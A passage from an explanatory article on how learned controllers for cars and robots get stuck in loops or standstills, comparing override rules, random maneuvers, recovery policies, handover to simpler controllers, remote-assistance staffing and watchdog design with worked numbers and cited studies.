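Override rules meant for safety can also create standstills. TransFuser normally checks for obstacles just ahead only while the car is creeping. When a single network applied the same check all the time, it had fewer collisions and other violations on CARLA's public leaderboard, but the share of each route it completed fell from 74% to 59%. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a similar problem on 160 simulated routes with unusual hazards. A driving network successfully completed 64% of them by itself, 56% with a rule that braked when other vehicles were too close, and 46% with a rule that slowed the car when the network seemed uncertain. In another example, a safeguard that could change only the car's speed avoided a collision by braking, but the car then stood still until time ran out.

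### Random actions

Some randomness can break a loop without any rule that detects it. How long this takes depends on how many correct actions the escape requires. Suppose a stuck robot has to take m particular actions in a row, and chooses each with probability q. If any wrong action puts it back where it started, the average wait is

(1/q^m − 1) / (1 − q) steps,

which is of the order of 1/q^m. With q = 0.1 and ten steps a second, the wait grows quickly:

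| Correct actions needed in a row | Average steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 second |
| 2 | 110 | 11 seconds |
| 4 | 11,110 | 19 minutes |
| 6 | 1,111,110 | 31 hours |

Choosing a whole maneuver at random can be much faster. If "reverse for six steps" is one of ten equally likely maneuvers and each takes six steps, the average wait is 60 steps, or six seconds.

But the other nine maneuvers may be dangerous. *AutoAgent0* compared random maneuvers with a cautious fallback that took over whenever checks rejected the network's plans. The share of successful routes was about the same, at 73% with random maneuvers and 74% with the fallback, but the car averaged 0.210 collisions per route with random maneuvers and 0.050 with the fallback.

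Randomness also disturbs a controller that is working properly. Katz suggests blocking an action with a very low probability at each step, so that a block eventually happens with probability 1. If the probability is 1 in 1,000 and the controller acts ten times a second, a stuck controller is blocked after 100 seconds on average, but a working one is also blocked unnecessarily an average of 864 times a day.

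It is better to act randomly only when there is evidence of a loop. Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, studied a simple program that stores every state it has visited since its last reward. When it returns to one of them, it chooses a random action and stores it as the new policy for that state. They proved that the policy eventually stops changing if every state has an action that is certain to lead closer to a reward, and if the random choices don't neglect any option forever. The proof doesn't limit how long this takes, and it assumes that no action is harmful. The program must also detect exact repeats of a state, and a robot with a camera may never encounter one.

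### Handing over control

The simplest handover is a reset, which wipes the controller's memory or gives a software agent a new transcript. A reset helps only if the new starting point is outside the trap. For example, a reset that filled the invented sender's window with three loss-free rates of 80 would leave it stuck at 80.

A recovery policy is a separate controller for freeing a stuck system. When Fatima and colleagues' system detects a stalled car, it runs a series of reverse and forward movements for up to 30 steps. If the car exceeds 5 km/h, the recovery has succeeded and control returns to the network. But when they added these movements to a network that had trained without them, its reward fell in all three driving scenarios. They attribute this to the network being unprepared for the interventions. Further training with the recovery movements active improved the results.

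In *AutoAgent0*, when a separate set of checks rejects all of the driving network's plans, a language model that can interpret images selects a recovery maneuver, such as creeping, reversing or steering around an obstacle. If the maneuver also fails the checks, the model receives the reasons and can revise it. The share of successful routes was 83%, up from 74% with the cautious fallback. Collisions also rose, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, though the driving network alone averaged 0.445. The language model takes seconds to respond, which may be fine for a stationary car but is too slow for an emergency.

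Another option is to hand over to a simpler controller that reliably reaches the goal, even if it is slow or wasteful. This works if the simpler controller keeps control until it finishes, but frequent switching can prevent the system from ever reaching the goal. Suppose a robot stands halfway along a ten-metre corridor with a charger at each end. One controller always drives left and the other always drives right, so either would reach a charger on its own. If they swap control every three metres, the robot goes back and forth forever.

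*An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) solves this by limiting how often the learned controller can act. A second network, called a critic, estimates how good each state is, with zero as the highest possible value. The learned controller may act if the estimate has risen by at least a fixed amount since the last time the controller passed this test. Otherwise the simpler controller acts. If the estimate starts at −50 and must rise by 0.1 each time, the learned controller can pass at most 500 times. It can also act occasionally without passing, but the chance of this shrinks towards zero at every step. Eventually only the simpler controller acts, and it completes the task.

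The combination provably reaches the goal with at least the probability guaranteed for the simpler controller. It also learned faster than standard algorithms on six simulated tasks, including a pendulum and a wheeled robot. Engineers have long known how to write simple controllers for such tasks, but finding one with a proved guarantee is much harder for a car in city traffic.

### When a whole fleet asks for help

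Remote workers can handle situations that no programmer expected, but a fleet that gets stuck all at once can overwhelm them, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every ten hours on average. That makes 100 requests an hour, which keeps fewer than two workers busy, so five are normally enough. If 300 cars need help at once, five workers take an hour to help them all. Helping them all within two minutes would take 150 workers.

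*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) found that simultaneous requests strongly affect how many workers a remote driving center needs. The result may also apply to requests that arrive in quick succession. A center staffed for the average number of requests per hour would therefore have too few workers.

Watchdogs can make the surge worse. If an event stops 300 cars at once and every watchdog waits 60 seconds, all 300 cars call for help together a minute later. Varying the waiting times would spread out the calls but wouldn't reduce the total work. An answer that covered many cars, such as an instruction for every junction in a blacked-out area, would help more. Each car also needs a second timer for the wait for an answer, and something safe to do when that timer runs out, such as pulling over if the way is clear.

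### When the remedy gets stuck too

A controller and its watchdog form a new closed loop, which can also get stuck. The small thermostat network from earlier lets the room cool to 25°F whenever the temperature falls below about 41.7°F. Suppose a watchdog turns on the heating after 100 steps without a good temperature, warms the room to 40°F and hands back control. The network then lets the room cool to 25°F again, and the cycle repeats forever. If the watchdog heated the room to 43°F instead, the network would then warm it to 65°F. The watchdog should therefore keep control until the system reaches a state from which the network is known to work.

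Fatima and colleagues' system could alternate in the same way. If a recovery fails, control returns to the network, and the system can start another if the car stays still. They limit the number of recoveries per episode to prevent an endless loop, but a car that reaches the limit may remain stuck. In one passage, they describe the limit as five successful recoveries. If failed attempts don't count, a car that never gets moving would never reach it.

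A safer design takes a stronger measure each time an attempt fails. A car might creep forward first, then reverse, then call a remote worker, and finally request a tow truck. The count of attempts should reset only after real progress, such as getting through the junction where the car was stuck. If any brief movement reset it, the car could keep repeating the first step.

Override rules can also block each other. Katz describes a network with two possible actions and two rules. The first rule requires the second action for certain inputs, and the second rule forbids that action after three uses in a row. If one of those inputs arrives right after the third use, the rules block both actions and the system stops. Neither rule causes this alone, so Katz recommends using a verification program to check the whole set for deadlocks whenever an engineer adds a rule.
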